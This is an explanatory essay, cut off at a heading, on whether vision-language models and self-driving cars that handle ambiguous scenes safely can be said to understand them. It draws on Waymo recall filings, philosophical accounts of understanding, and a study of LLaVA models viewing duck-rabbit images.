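# Robustness to ambiguity in vision-language models and self-driving systems as evidence about machine understanding

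## Ambiguous situations, vision-language models and self-driving systems

A vision-language model (VLM) is a model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A self-driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, within set operating limits. Both encounter situations that can be interpreted in more than one way, and both sometimes handle them well. For example, a VLM may respond with a question about which of two people the user means, and a self-driving car may slow down until the road ahead is clear. Some people take this as a sign that the machine understands what it sees. Both kinds of system also fail in conditions unlike those in their training data, which other people take as a sign that they lack understanding.

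Suppose a driverless car approaches a junction on a green light. Roadworks have closed half the street, and a line of cones leads into what is normally the oncoming lane. A worker in a reflective vest stands by the first cone, swinging one arm from the elbow. The worker may want the car to come through or slow down, or may be beckoning a colleague in a digger behind the fence without having noticed the car. The car brakes, waits until the worker turns to face it and waves again, then follows the cones at walking pace.

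That is a safe response, but it is harder to say what it shows about the car, because quite different mechanisms could have produced behaviour that looks the same to a bystander. The software might relate the worker, the cones and the light to one another, so that the worker's signal outranks the green light. It might contain a rule to brake for anyone standing within a few metres of the lane, in which case the car would also have braked for a worker who wasn't signalling. Or the car might have sent a query to a company office, where an employee looked at the camera pictures and suggested a path (remote assistance).

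A car run by Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, made a mistake when faced with a construction worker's waving arm. According to Futurism, a human driver would probably have followed the signal easily.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

A situation, image or instruction is ambiguous when the available evidence allows two or more readings of it. A second look, another camera angle or a question may resolve an ambiguity in a single frame. The remedy depends on what exactly is unclear.

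An image is perceptually ambiguous when it can be seen as either of two objects. The standard example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing from the 1890s in which the duck's beak doubles as the rabbit's ears. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, call such pictures bistable. The image doesn't change, but it supports mutually exclusive interpretations, and people typically report one at a time. For comparison, they also used pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side, which are unambiguous because both labels are true.

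Referential ambiguity occurs when a question could equally plausibly refer to several things in an image. In an example from *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026), a photograph shows four cars and the question is "What brand is this vehicle?" Each car is easy to recognise, but the wording does not settle which one the speaker means, so examining the image more closely will not help. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and stresses that models should also answer directly when the question is clear. If only one man is in the picture, a request for clarification in response to "What is the man holding?" would be unhelpful.

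This kind of ambiguity comes in degrees. Jang and Kim sorted photographs by how many objects stand out in them, scoring each object on its size (weight 0.7) and its position relative to the centre (weight 0.3). They expect a direct answer even to a vague "this" when one object is prominent, a list of answers when there are two or three, and a clarifying question when there are five or more. They asked people to choose a strategy for 200 of these items. Agreement was nearly complete where the object was explicit or obvious (98 of 100), but fell to 64 of 100 across the two more ambiguous groups. People therefore often disagree about how to respond to ambiguous questions, which limits how precisely anyone can score a machine on them.

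Intentional ambiguity is uncertainty about what a person means by a movement, or whether they mean anything by it. In *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) define gestures as deliberate movements meant to convey intent. Many hand movements near a road are not gestures in this sense, such as adjusting a hat or shoulder bag. Even careful viewers can have trouble identifying a gesture. One clip in the collection was labelled "nod", but the researcher who went through the videos could not find the nod after repeated viewings.

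Even if a pedestrian's movement is a gesture, its meaning may be unclear. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, separate what a person is about to do from what that person wants others to do. A raised palm can mean "I am crossing" or "you, stop". One signal they filmed means "stop" for the car in front and "pass" for other traffic. They also distinguish formal direction, such as a police officer's, from informal direction by a passer-by with no authority.

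The last kind, normative ambiguity, arises when the facts are clear but two rules conflict. Suppose a school bus has stopped with its stop arm out, so traffic must stay put, and an ambulance comes up behind, so traffic must make way. The driver needs a ranking of the rules or a way to satisfy both, which better sensors would not provide. Both duties come up in engineering practice. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, Waymo describes cars that moved off before a school bus had finished its stop signal, and also mentions design features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* poses another such case, in which someone who is not a police officer waves you through a red light. The gesture is clear, but you have to decide whether that person has the authority to override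 the light.

Real scenes combine different kinds of ambiguity. At the roadworks, the intention behind the swinging arm is unclear, and the green light and the cones give conflicting instructions about where to drive.

### The two kinds of system

Most VLMs join two learned parts, a vision encoder and a language model. In the LLaVA family, which Takatsuki and colleagues studied, the vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model then produces its answer one fragment of text at a time, each time assigning a probability to every possible next fragment. A model shown the duck-rabbit can therefore give weight to both "duck" and "rabbit" internally but print only one of them. A vision-language-action model extends this design to output actions as well,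 such as a path for a car.

In a self-driving system, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the input, and software locates the car, identifies what is around it, predicts how other road users will move and plans a path. Engineers grade driving automation on the Society of Automotive Engineers' six-level scale, described in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023). Up to level 2, a human must watch the road at all times. At level 3, the system drives by itself in limited conditions, with a human ready to take over on request. Level 4 systems, such as driverless taxis, need no human driver within their limits, and level 5 systems would have no such limits. Some self-driving systems contain a VLM and others do not, so a finding about one kind of machine does not necessarily apply to the other.

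The learned parts of both systems get their abilities from training data, the examples engineers use to adjust a model until its outputs are close to the ones they want. For an object detector, these are pictures in which people have drawn boxes around cars and pedestrians. In *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018), the computer scientist Brian Ziebart says that ten people asked to draw these boxes will probably draw ten different ones, for example because some include the hidden legs of a man sitting in a car and some do not. If the training procedure treats one box as the only correct one, the model gets no information that the case was ambiguous.

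Robustness means keeping acceptable performance when conditions vary from the usual ones. It is always robustness to something: a detector may cope well with glare and badly with snow. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data in kind or in frequency, in a way that matters to the task. Davey illustrates this with a detector that learned from clear daytime pictures. It might recognise objects 80% of the time by day and 40% on a rainy night, while remaining just as confident. (The figures are there to make the point and do not come from a test.)

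A new example is not necessarily out-of-distribution (OOD). Developers routinely hold back part of their data for testing, and success on it shows that the model has done more than memorize its training examples. But as Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine understanding*, held-back examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so good results on them may not extend to other kinds of conditions.

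### Ambiguous is not the same as unfamiliar

A situation is ambiguous if the evidence allows more than one reading, and familiar if it resembles what the system has learned from. It can therefore be familiar but ambiguous, or unfamiliar but unambiguous.

The ambiguous duck-rabbit image has been in textbooks for more than a century, and the training data of a model that learned from the web may include it many times, together with the explanation. A model that replies "this can be a duck or a rabbit" may be repeating a caption. Because of this risk, Takatsuki and colleagues generated 50 new images that change between duck and rabbit when turned, although none of their models identified the original as an illusion when asked for a general description.

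A lorry lying on its side across a motorway is the reverse case. It is rare in driving footage, and the roof or underside of its trailer looks little like the rear doors in a detector's usual input. But the only sensible interpretation is that a large object is blocking the road, so ambiguity would not explain a car driving into it.

A makeshift road closure can be both unfamiliar and ambiguous. Three cones and a parked van may match nothing in the training data and also leave it unclear which lane is shut. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones: they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, "and/or" they failed to recognise the zone. These faults differ, because a car with the first may have detected the zone but given it too little weight.

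Hand signals also tend to be rare and hard to read. Bossen and colleagues cite a figure of 2.7% for road crossings in which pedestrians communicate explicitly, and Tran and colleagues found gestures directed at the vehicle in only 23 of the 346 clips they started from. A system that learns from ordinary driving will therefore see few of them.

A system's good answer to a famous ambiguous picture is little evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar conditions. Nor can we infer much from a crash in such conditions about whether the system can keep two interpretations open. People who argue that machines understand tend to cite ambiguous cases, while those who argue that they don't tend to cite unfamiliar ones.

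### The argument and the counter-argument

The favourable inference is an old one in the industry. In Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* (2017), the company described a car that stayed put after its light turned green because an ambulance was approaching from the right. It introduced the example with the words "Our vehicles understand that emergency vehicles behave differently". Two years later Salon (2019) carried a report on a Waymo car that stopped at a dead traffic light and waited for a police officer's signal to proceed. That report spoke more cautiously of a situation that the cars could now "deal with". Between dealing with a situation and understanding it there is a step, and the argument under examination makes it explicit:

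1. The system responds safely to ambiguous situations, across many cases.
2. The best explanation of these responses is that the system grasps how the situation hangs together.
3. So the system understands the situations it handles.

This is an inference to the best explanation, from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it. The conclusion does not follow with certainty, and it is no stronger than the comparison with rival hypotheses in step 2.

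The phrase "hangs together" comes from a common philosophical starting point, quoted by Chen and colleagues, that to understand is to see how things hang together. Accounts of understanding soon diverge from there. Sohn, Reis and colleagues (2025) offer a more definite account for driving in *A Framework for a Capability-driven Evaluation of Scenario Understanding*. They divide scenario understanding into description (what is where, how it is moving, and which physical and traffic rules constrain it) and anticipation (how the scene may develop), and define it as the union of the two, Φ<sub>U</sub> = Φ<sub>D</sub> ∪ Φ<sub>A</sub>. At the roadworks, understanding would include connecting the arm with the cones and the digger, and anticipating what happens if the car drives on.

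Defending step 2 requires cases in which a system that grasps the situation would behave differently from one that follows a simpler cue. Bossen and colleagues describe a scene that fails this test, in which a traffic controller waves the car forward while the light is green. A system that had learned only to go on green would also do the right thing. If the controller instead held up a palm under the same green light, that system would still go, while one that grasped the situation would stop.

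The counter-argument starts from failure. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers often treat a failure to generalise as a failure of understanding, as when a model misclassifies a familiar object seen from an unusual angle. The road supplies its own examples, among them the construction-zone incidents after which, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state barred the company's cars from its freeways. In the same form, the reasoning runs:

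1. The system fails in unfamiliar situations, including some that people find easy.
2. The best explanation of these failures is that the system relies on patterns that held in its training data, and does not grasp how the situation hangs together.
3. So the system does not understand the situations it handles, even those it handles safely.

Here too there are alternatives to step 2. The sensors may have missed the object, or the planner may have ranked two hazards wrongly. The situation may also have been one that confuses people the first time they encounter it. Hogan recalls being "plenty confused" on first encountering a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan still slowed down and stayed behind the police car, whereas a Waymo car in the same situation tried to get past.

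Both first steps can be true of the same car in the same week, so the dispute is mostly about the second steps. The dispute is also only about understanding. Whether a car is safe enough to carry passengers depends on how often and how badly it causes harm, which a regulator can measure without deciding what, if anything, the car understands.

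## What it means for a machine to understand, and why robustness counts as evidence

The argument from safe behaviour and the argument from failure both depend on whether a system grasps how the parts of a situation relate, and researchers disagree about what that takes. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, who studies how to test AI models for understanding, says there is "definitely no consensus" on what it means to understand. Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, so any claim about machine understanding answers a question of the form "Does S understand T?" They then set out the different things a person could mean by "understand", without trying to choose among them.

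### Which system, and understanding of what

The question "Do self-driving cars understand the road?" doesn't specify what the car is supposed to understand or what kind of understanding is meant. It could be about the meaning of a stop sign, the way a row of cones changes who has priority, or what a man at the kerb wants. A car might understand one of these and not the others. The relevant kind of understanding may also depend on what is being understood, since understanding a person could be quite unlike understanding a programming language.

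Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels of system. A base system is a general type of technique, such as neural networks. A trained system is one model after training, with its settings frozen. An embedded system is a trained system that can also draw on outside resources while it runs, such as the internet or a person's instructions. A distributed system is a group of trained systems and resources working as a unit, which may understand something that no single member understands.

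When a self-driving car waits for a roadworker's second wave and then follows the cones, the episode is evidence about a trained system only if the software found the path by itself. If remote assistance supplied the path, the episode supports at most a claim about the car and the remote employee together. The same issue arises on a smaller scale when a VLM asks "Which man do you mean?" The model produces the question unaided, but the model and the user together produce the correct answer that follows.

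The level also limits how far a result generalizes. A test of one trained model does not justify a claim about VLMs as a class. A software update gives a taxi company a new trained system, so last year's findings may not apply to it.

### What a test score means

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far a dropped object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements: so far in one second, so far in two, and so on. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws:

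d = 0.5 × g × t²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and t is the time in seconds. For three seconds, the formula gives 44.1 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real objects in the table, so EQUATION can do worse than LOOK-UP on times the table covers. On the imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

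Two fictional scientists accept these scores but disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply, and running the same test again would not settle it. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because she thinks good performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, which is at best implicit in LOOK-UP's table. He treats a score as only indirect evidence of what a program contains.

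Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding a subject means having the right internal representation of it. Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, on which understanding is a matter of what a system can do. But a supporter of the ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP. When both programs are asked about 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no answer. If the relevant ability is predicting falls in general, EQUATION has more of it, regardless of how the programs did on the first test.

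Both accounts can therefore favour EQUATION, and its success at 2.5 seconds matters on both, but for different reasons. On the ability-based account, success on new cases is part of understanding. On the model-based account, it is evidence that the program contains the law and not just a list, which inspecting the code could overrule. The same distinction applies to robustness. Chen and colleagues note that an ability-based account can equate deeper understanding with better or broader performance, including on OOD inputs. On a model-based account, an OOD test can only provide evidence of understanding.

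Each account has a weak point. If understanding is an ability, we have to say which ability a finite set of results has shown. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? If understanding is having an internal model, we have to say which internal properties count and how to find them, and the available methods can be unreliable. The system must also use its internal model. We would hesitate to say that a person understood Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a brain scan showed that they had encoded it. A model trained on taxi routes showed the opposite mismatch, giving good directions that implied an impossible street map.

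On an ability-based account, the car's safe response to the worker's swinging arm is one small part of understanding roadworks. The car also needs many other abilities, such as stopping for a raised palm, ignoring a wave meant for the digger, and coping when someone has knocked the cones over. On a model-based account, the response is evidence of understanding, but only weak evidence if a rule to brake near pedestrians would have produced the same behaviour. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Chen and colleagues cite, ties understanding to the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" Ambiguous scenes suit this test well because small changes to them, such as a turned head or a second wave, alter what the driver should do.

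### Causal history and experience

Chen and colleagues describe two further requirements that someone might add to either account, one of which concerns causal history, or etiology. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "class 949". This is a judgement about strawberries because people trained the system on pictures of strawberries and had strawberries in mind when they labelled them. In another example, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex. It has never met a different woman, Alex B., who would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If it seems wrong to say that the system understands Alex B., the reason must lie in its history, because its contents and abilities fit both women equally well.

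This requirement can even strengthen the case for LOOK-UP, because if its entries come from real measurements, they link it directly to objects falling through air on Earth. It would still be generous to say that LOOK-UP understands gravity. Under the same requirement, two self-driving cars could handle an ambiguous gesture equally well but differ in understanding, for example because one learned from real pedestrians and the other from simulated ones. Chen and colleagues point out that synthetic data can improve performance while weakening the causal link to the world.

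The other requirement is subjective experience. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen, who did not help write the framework, tells the Harvard Gazette that we assume a person who says "It's raining" has felt rain on the skin, and that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". Being embedded in the world could also be a matter of causal history, and a car with sensors and wheels has more of that than a chatbot. If Chen means that understanding requires feeling something, safe driving is almost no evidence either way, because there is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine.

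### Why people look for understanding in the first place

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, connect robustness to understanding, and not just to usefulness, by asking what people need the concept of understanding for. We depend on pilots, doctors and teachers, and have to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. We want them to have robust competence, a stable and flexible ability to succeed across many situations. This is hard to observe because we usually see only a small part of someone's past performance, mostly in routine conditions, where fragile competence looks much the same.

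Queloz and Beckmann's Proxy Hypothesis is that the concept of understanding developed as an efficient stand-in for robust competence. To judge a mechanic's competence, we can ask why an engine overheats instead of watching the mechanic work for ten years. A novice driver may know the rule "if the temperature gauge is in the red, pull over". The mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid cools the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, and so can work out which repair will help. On this view, to understand a domain is to have a structure-sensitive mental model of it, one that preserves the relations between its parts. Such a model makes the domain's data easier to predict and compress.

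Robust competence can come from sources other than understanding. Achilles was formidable in battle mainly because of his strength, speed and reflexes, which Queloz and Beckmann do not count as understanding. Similarly, a driverless car with sensors on every side, quick reactions and a strong tendency to slow down may deal safely with a wide range of ambiguous scenes, and its success may have more in common with Achilles's than with the mechanic's.

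The link between prediction and compression has a simple mathematical form. Let L be the length of a description in bits, D the data and M a model. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

that is, if describing the model, and then whatever the model fails to predict, takes fewer bits than writing out the raw data. Suppose you have to report each hour whether it is raining. That takes 24 symbols a day. If you know that a cold front brings six hours of rain, you can send the starting hour and any exceptions.

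The second term, L(D | M), measures surprise. An outcome to which the model gave probability P adds −log₂ P bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 adds one bit and one with probability 1/1000 adds about ten. Suppose a certain kind of wave means "come through" half the time and is meant for somebody else the other half. If a model gives each reading 50%, every wave adds one bit. If it puts 99.9% on "come through", a wave adds almost nothing when the model is right and about ten bits when it is wrong, an average of about five. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, then, a good model of road users would stay undecided about that wave. However, a system could reach the same 50% by counting past waves, with no model of what waving is for.

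A learner must predict future data but has only past data to learn from. Queloz and Beckmann warn that superficial correlations can shorten the description of past data without shortening that of future data. If every person directing traffic in the training footage wears an orange vest, a self-driving system can learn to recognise them by the vest, and then fail to recognise a passer-by in a grey coat who is waving cars round a crash. Testing a system in unfamiliar conditions can help show whether it has learned a model of the domain or only a correlation that happened to fit the training data, which is a good reason to treat robustness as evidence of understanding.

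### Five indicators, and who finds them hard to fake

Nobody can see a mental model directly, so Queloz and Beckmann list five indicators of its presence:

- **Principled explanation:** stating concisely the principles behind something, without incidental detail.
- **Accurate prediction:** forecasting new data.
- **Success on hard cases:** solving especially difficult problems of a kind not seen before.
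- **Handling counterfactuals:** saying, in a coherent way, what would happen if conditions were different.
- **Patterned error:** making mistakes that reflect the limits of the model's assumptions, where someone without understanding would fail erratically.

EQUATION is an example of patterned error. Because it leaves out air resistance, it overestimates how far things fall, especially light objects and long drops. Anyone who knows the formula can predict where it will be wrong.

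An ambiguous road scene can serve as a hard case, and changing one detail turns it into a counterfactual. Safe handling of a varied set of such scenes would therefore meet two or three of the five indicators. But Queloz and Beckmann say it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to meet the indicators consistently without having the mental model. A student who has not understood mechanics cannot get by on a million memorised problems, because human memory is too small, so a good answer to a hard problem is good evidence that the student understands. Queloz and Beckmann do not show that the same holds for a machine, which may have trained on more examples than any person could read.

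Chen and colleagues observe that OpenAI's GPT-4 could score in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A person who scores that well also has legal experience and the ability to apply the law to new cases, which the examiners rely on, but a model with the same score may have neither.

The Winograd schema challenge, a well-known test of ambiguity, ran into the same difficulty. The computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed it in 2012, and Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* describes it. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", "it" is the cup. If the last word is "empty" instead, "it" is the bottle. Answering correctly seems to require knowing how pouring works. The best program in a 2016 competition got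 58%, little better than guessing. By 2021 language models had reached about 97% on one set of schemas, roughly the human level.

Some of that success came from shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but are not what makes it right. A model can interpret "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster" correctly by associating sports cars with speed, without knowing anything about overtaking. One study therefore scored models on matched pairs of sentences and gave credit only when both answers were correct. The models scored well below people on this test, although they had come close when each sentence counted separately. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the scores are out of date, but the method still makes sense for driving. The traffic controller's wave and raised palm under the same green light are a matched pair of this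 kind, and a car should get credit only for handling both.

A system may also understand something without showing the usual indicators. Queloz and Beckmann argue that human understanding is simple enough to state because experts have to show others what they know and pass it on. They expect a network trained only for accuracy, which is under no such pressure, to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. A driving network that cannot explain why it waited may therefore still have a good model of the scene. A VLM's fluent explanation is also weaker evidence of understanding than a person's, because the model has learned from a great deal of text in which people explain things.

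### The inference from brittleness

The best-known case against machine understanding starts from unreliability. In 1986 the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the phrase in a newspaper essay, reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019). *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) describes the barrier as a supposed difference between humans, who actually understand the situations they meet, and machines, which do not yet understand in a human-like way.

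The essay's evidence was a series of errors that people would not make. Vision programs failed when researchers changed the lighting or added a little noise. An elephant pasted into the corner of a living-room picture caused programs to misidentify other objects in the room. Unusual light might stop a self-driving car from detecting a person about to cross, and a few inconspicuous stickers could make a car's vision system misread a stop sign. Mitchell concluded that a lack of understanding leaves such programs open to unexpected errors. The 2020 article, a workshop report, claims only that this lack "may underlie" the limits on their reliability.

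Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) make the usual inference in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* when they call the brittleness of AI systems, meaning their unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, a key indicator "of their lack of understanding". Their examples include driving systems, which they say do not understand the subtle eye contact and body language that drivers and pedestrians use to avoid accidents. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reason similarly from the telltale mistakes of language models, according to *Understanding Understanding* (2024).

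If understanding brings robust competence, then a lack of robust competence counts against understanding. Queloz and Beckmann cite Mitchell and Krakauer's sentence as an example of the inference people would naturally make if the concept of understanding exists to track robust competence. But the argument that driverless cars understand because they behave safely needs the converse, that robust competence comes only (or mostly) from understanding, and the example of Achilles counts against that. A person can therefore consistently treat brittleness as evidence against understanding without treating safe behaviour as evidence for it.

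Caution alone would be weak evidence of understanding. Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, retells a story from a Tesla user whose car kept braking hard at the same spot for no apparent reason. A billboard beside the road showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign. Huckins (2024), in *GPT-4 is all talk and not much understanding, says this AI expert*, dates the user's video to April 2021, when Tesla's system still required a human driver to watch the road. Stopping is usually the careful choice when a sign might be real, though braking abruptly without cause can also be dangerous. Mitchell considers the episode a failure of understanding because the system recognised the sign but not its context.

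The Tesla case also raises a problem for treating patterned error as a sign of understanding. The car made the same mistake at the same poster in the same place every time. Shortcuts also produce regular mistakes, so a pattern of errors is evidence of understanding only if it points to a sensible simplification, as EQUATION's does.

Mitchell thinks machines lack internal models of the world that reflect the causes of events and not merely correlations between them, and takes their brittleness as evidence. If understanding depends on such models, safe handling of ambiguity would be some evidence of it, provided the response depended on the right context and remained safe in unfamiliar variations of the situation. Two of the workshop's correlates of understanding in living creatures are especially relevant. In active perception, a creature seeks out information and uses it to decide where to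 look next. Metacognition, the ability to model one's own thinking, lets a creature know that it needs more information before it can solve a problem. A car that waits until the worker turns round, or a VLM that asks which man the user means, does something that at least resembles these behaviours. The workshop's participants offered them as correlates, not a definition, and Mitchell's report says that autonomous cars had not achieved humanlike understanding, though they sense their surroundings and act on them.

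Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey in which 480 language researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They also ask whether enormous systems of correlations might produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, or a new, nonhuman form of it, and whether it would still make sense to call those correlations "spurious". If there is a nonhuman form of understanding, failures that look bizarre to us would show that a system lacks humanlike understanding, but would leave open whether it understands in some other way.

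### Understanding as competence

Some philosophers, including two discussed by Queloz and Beckmann, see no need to look for anything beyond performance. Robert Brandom holds that understanding is practical mastery: a mathematics student should practise making the moves until they come reliably, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on. Philipp Koralus holds that competence is what matters in the notion of understanding, and that we should concentrate on it in both artificial intelligence and human reasoning.

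On this view, handling ambiguity safely matters most. If a car responds properly to waving arms, raised palms and misplaced cones, in all their variety on real roads, it has mastered them, and there is no further question of whether it understands. This standard is demanding, because a car that copes on clear days but fails in fog has not fully mastered driving, and each failure in unfamiliar conditions means that it understands less.

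Queloz and Beckmann object that competence is a property of behaviour, while understanding is a property of how a mind is organised. Two agents with the same track record may differ inside, and only one of them may draw the right conclusions in new cases. A defender of the competence view can reply that if the two would behave differently in new cases, they already differ in robust competence, so there is still no need for a separate inner property. The objection seems to establish only that we have a practical reason to look at how a system works inside, since we can't observe behaviour that has not happened yet. Chen and colleagues give the same reason for a supporter of the ability-based account to look there.

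### Why behaviour might never be enough

At the other extreme, two thought experiments are meant to show that even perfect behaviour would not settle whether a machine understands. In *The Chinese Room*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching some symbols with others. He knows no Chinese, so the writing is just "meaningless squiggles" to him, but by following the rules he sends out replies that a native speaker might have written. "I still understand nothing", he says, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes. In the abstract of the original article, *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he concludes that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking". In his view, a machine could think only if it had causal powers equivalent to those of a brain.

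If Searle is right, safe handling of ambiguity is no evidence of understanding, however varied the cases, because a program could do all of it without understanding. Adding cameras does not obviously change this, since the person in Searle's Chinese room could receive camera readings as more symbols and send out steering commands without knowing that there is a road. A common reply is that the person is only one part of the room, and the whole arrangement of person, rules and paper might understand Chinese even if the person does not. In Chen and colleagues' terms, that would make the room a distributed system.

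The philosopher Ned Block argues for a narrower conclusion in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in every situation they face or might have faced, and still differ in that processing. His example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, but finds its replies in stored tables. A gap in LOOK-UP's table exposed it at 2.5 seconds, but Block's machine has no gaps, so no test of generalisation would expose it. For Block, then, safe handling of ambiguity shows nothing until we know how the system produced it, but inspecting the processing could in principle make it evidence. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows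 this.

No driving system could be a complete lookup table of the kind Block described. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, which is more than 10³⁰, and a car's cameras produce far larger pictures many times a second. Real software has to treat many different inputs alike, so it must pick up regularities, whether deep or shallow. It can still behave much like a table where its training data are dense. Something close to retrieval could therefore easily explain a correct response to a famous illusion or an everyday hand signal. A correct response to an ambiguity is much harder to explain that way if the training data contained nothing similar.

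## How vision-language models respond to ambiguous images and questions

A VLM is easier to examine than a self-driving car. Researchers can change one detail of a picture or question and run the model again. If the developers have released the model, researchers can also alter its internal computations. This lets them check whether a good response to an ambiguous picture depends on what is in the picture.

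### From patches to a word

LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of square patches. The vision encoder and the connecting layer turn each of the 576 patches into an image token, a list of numbers in the same format as those that represent fragments of text. The language model therefore processes a single sequence of image tokens, followed by the question and any part of the answer it has already produced.

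This sequence passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position collect information from earlier ones, so the position where the next word will go can draw on the patches that show a beak or an ear. After the last layer, the model gives each fragment w in its vocabulary a score z(w) and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

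The sum runs over every fragment v in the vocabulary. It cancels when we compare two fragments, so the balance between them depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(duck) / P(rabbit) = exp(z(duck) − z(rabbit))

If the difference is 0.1, "duck" is only about 1.1 times as likely as "rabbit", but a model that always prints the likeliest fragment will print "duck" every time. A small change to the picture that moves the difference to −0.1 will make it print "rabbit" every time. The printed answer therefore doesn't show how close the two readings were in likelihood.

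### One picture, one animal at a time

Takatsuki and colleagues measured these probabilities in five LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They repeated the behavioural tests on four open models with other designs: Qwen2-VL-7B, SmolVLM, IDEFICS2-8B and InstructBLIP. They asked each model to list every animal in the picture and began its answer with "I see a", so that the probabilities for the next fragment would show the balance between duck and rabbit.

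The researchers used the classic duck-rabbit and 50 new images of a type called Visual Anagrams. They generated 100 candidates with an image generator and kept the 50 in which a separate model, GPT-5-nano, named the intended animal at least four times out of five both before and after a quarter turn. Each image had a control picture showing its two animals side by side, along with versions of that picture showing only one of them.

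Turning the classic duck-rabbit drawing slightly changed the more likely answer from duck to rabbit. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the 50 new images also had a clear angle at which the preferred answer changed. The side-by-side pictures showed no such reversal. Because the images were new, recall of a familiar caption is a poor explanation of these results.

In the LLaVA models, a small red circle near the beak also shifted answers towards the duck, while a circle near the rabbit's mouth shifted them towards the rabbit. This pattern resembles where people look when they see each animal. The effect was less consistent in the other models.

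Verbal hints also worked, but they had little effect when the picture did not support the hinted reading. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hints such as "It starts with 'r'" raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on the ambiguous images, but left it at 0.03 to 0.05 on pictures that showed only the other animal. When the picture showed a plain rabbit and the hint was the letter d, the model moved towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey" more than towards "duck". Hints about meaning had weaker effects, which did not always make sense. "It's Easter" favoured the rabbit, but "It's not Easter" did not favour the duck, which looks more like word association than understanding of the sentence.

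To see whether the models would name both animals, the researchers used beam search, which follows several likely continuations of an answer at once. At the angle where duck and rabbit were most evenly balanced, the LLaVA models gave 0% to 12% of the probability to continuations that named more than one animal, compared with at least 98% for the side-by-side controls. So the models could list two animals but rarely did so for a single ambiguous shape. Adding "There are two animals" to the prompt raised the share to between 37% and 56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, but had little effect on three of the four other designs.

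The number of objects in an image seems to affect how the models respond. Asked how many objects were in the picture, the LLaVA models gave "1" a probability of 0.88 to 0.99 for the ambiguous images and "2" a probability of 0.87 to 0.99 for the controls. They were less consistent about a drawing that combines a raven and a bear, where either animal can serve as the background to the other. The three models that gave "1" a lower probability for this drawing put 43% to 51% of the probability on naming both animals, while the two that gave "1" a high probability named only one animal.

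### Both readings inside the network

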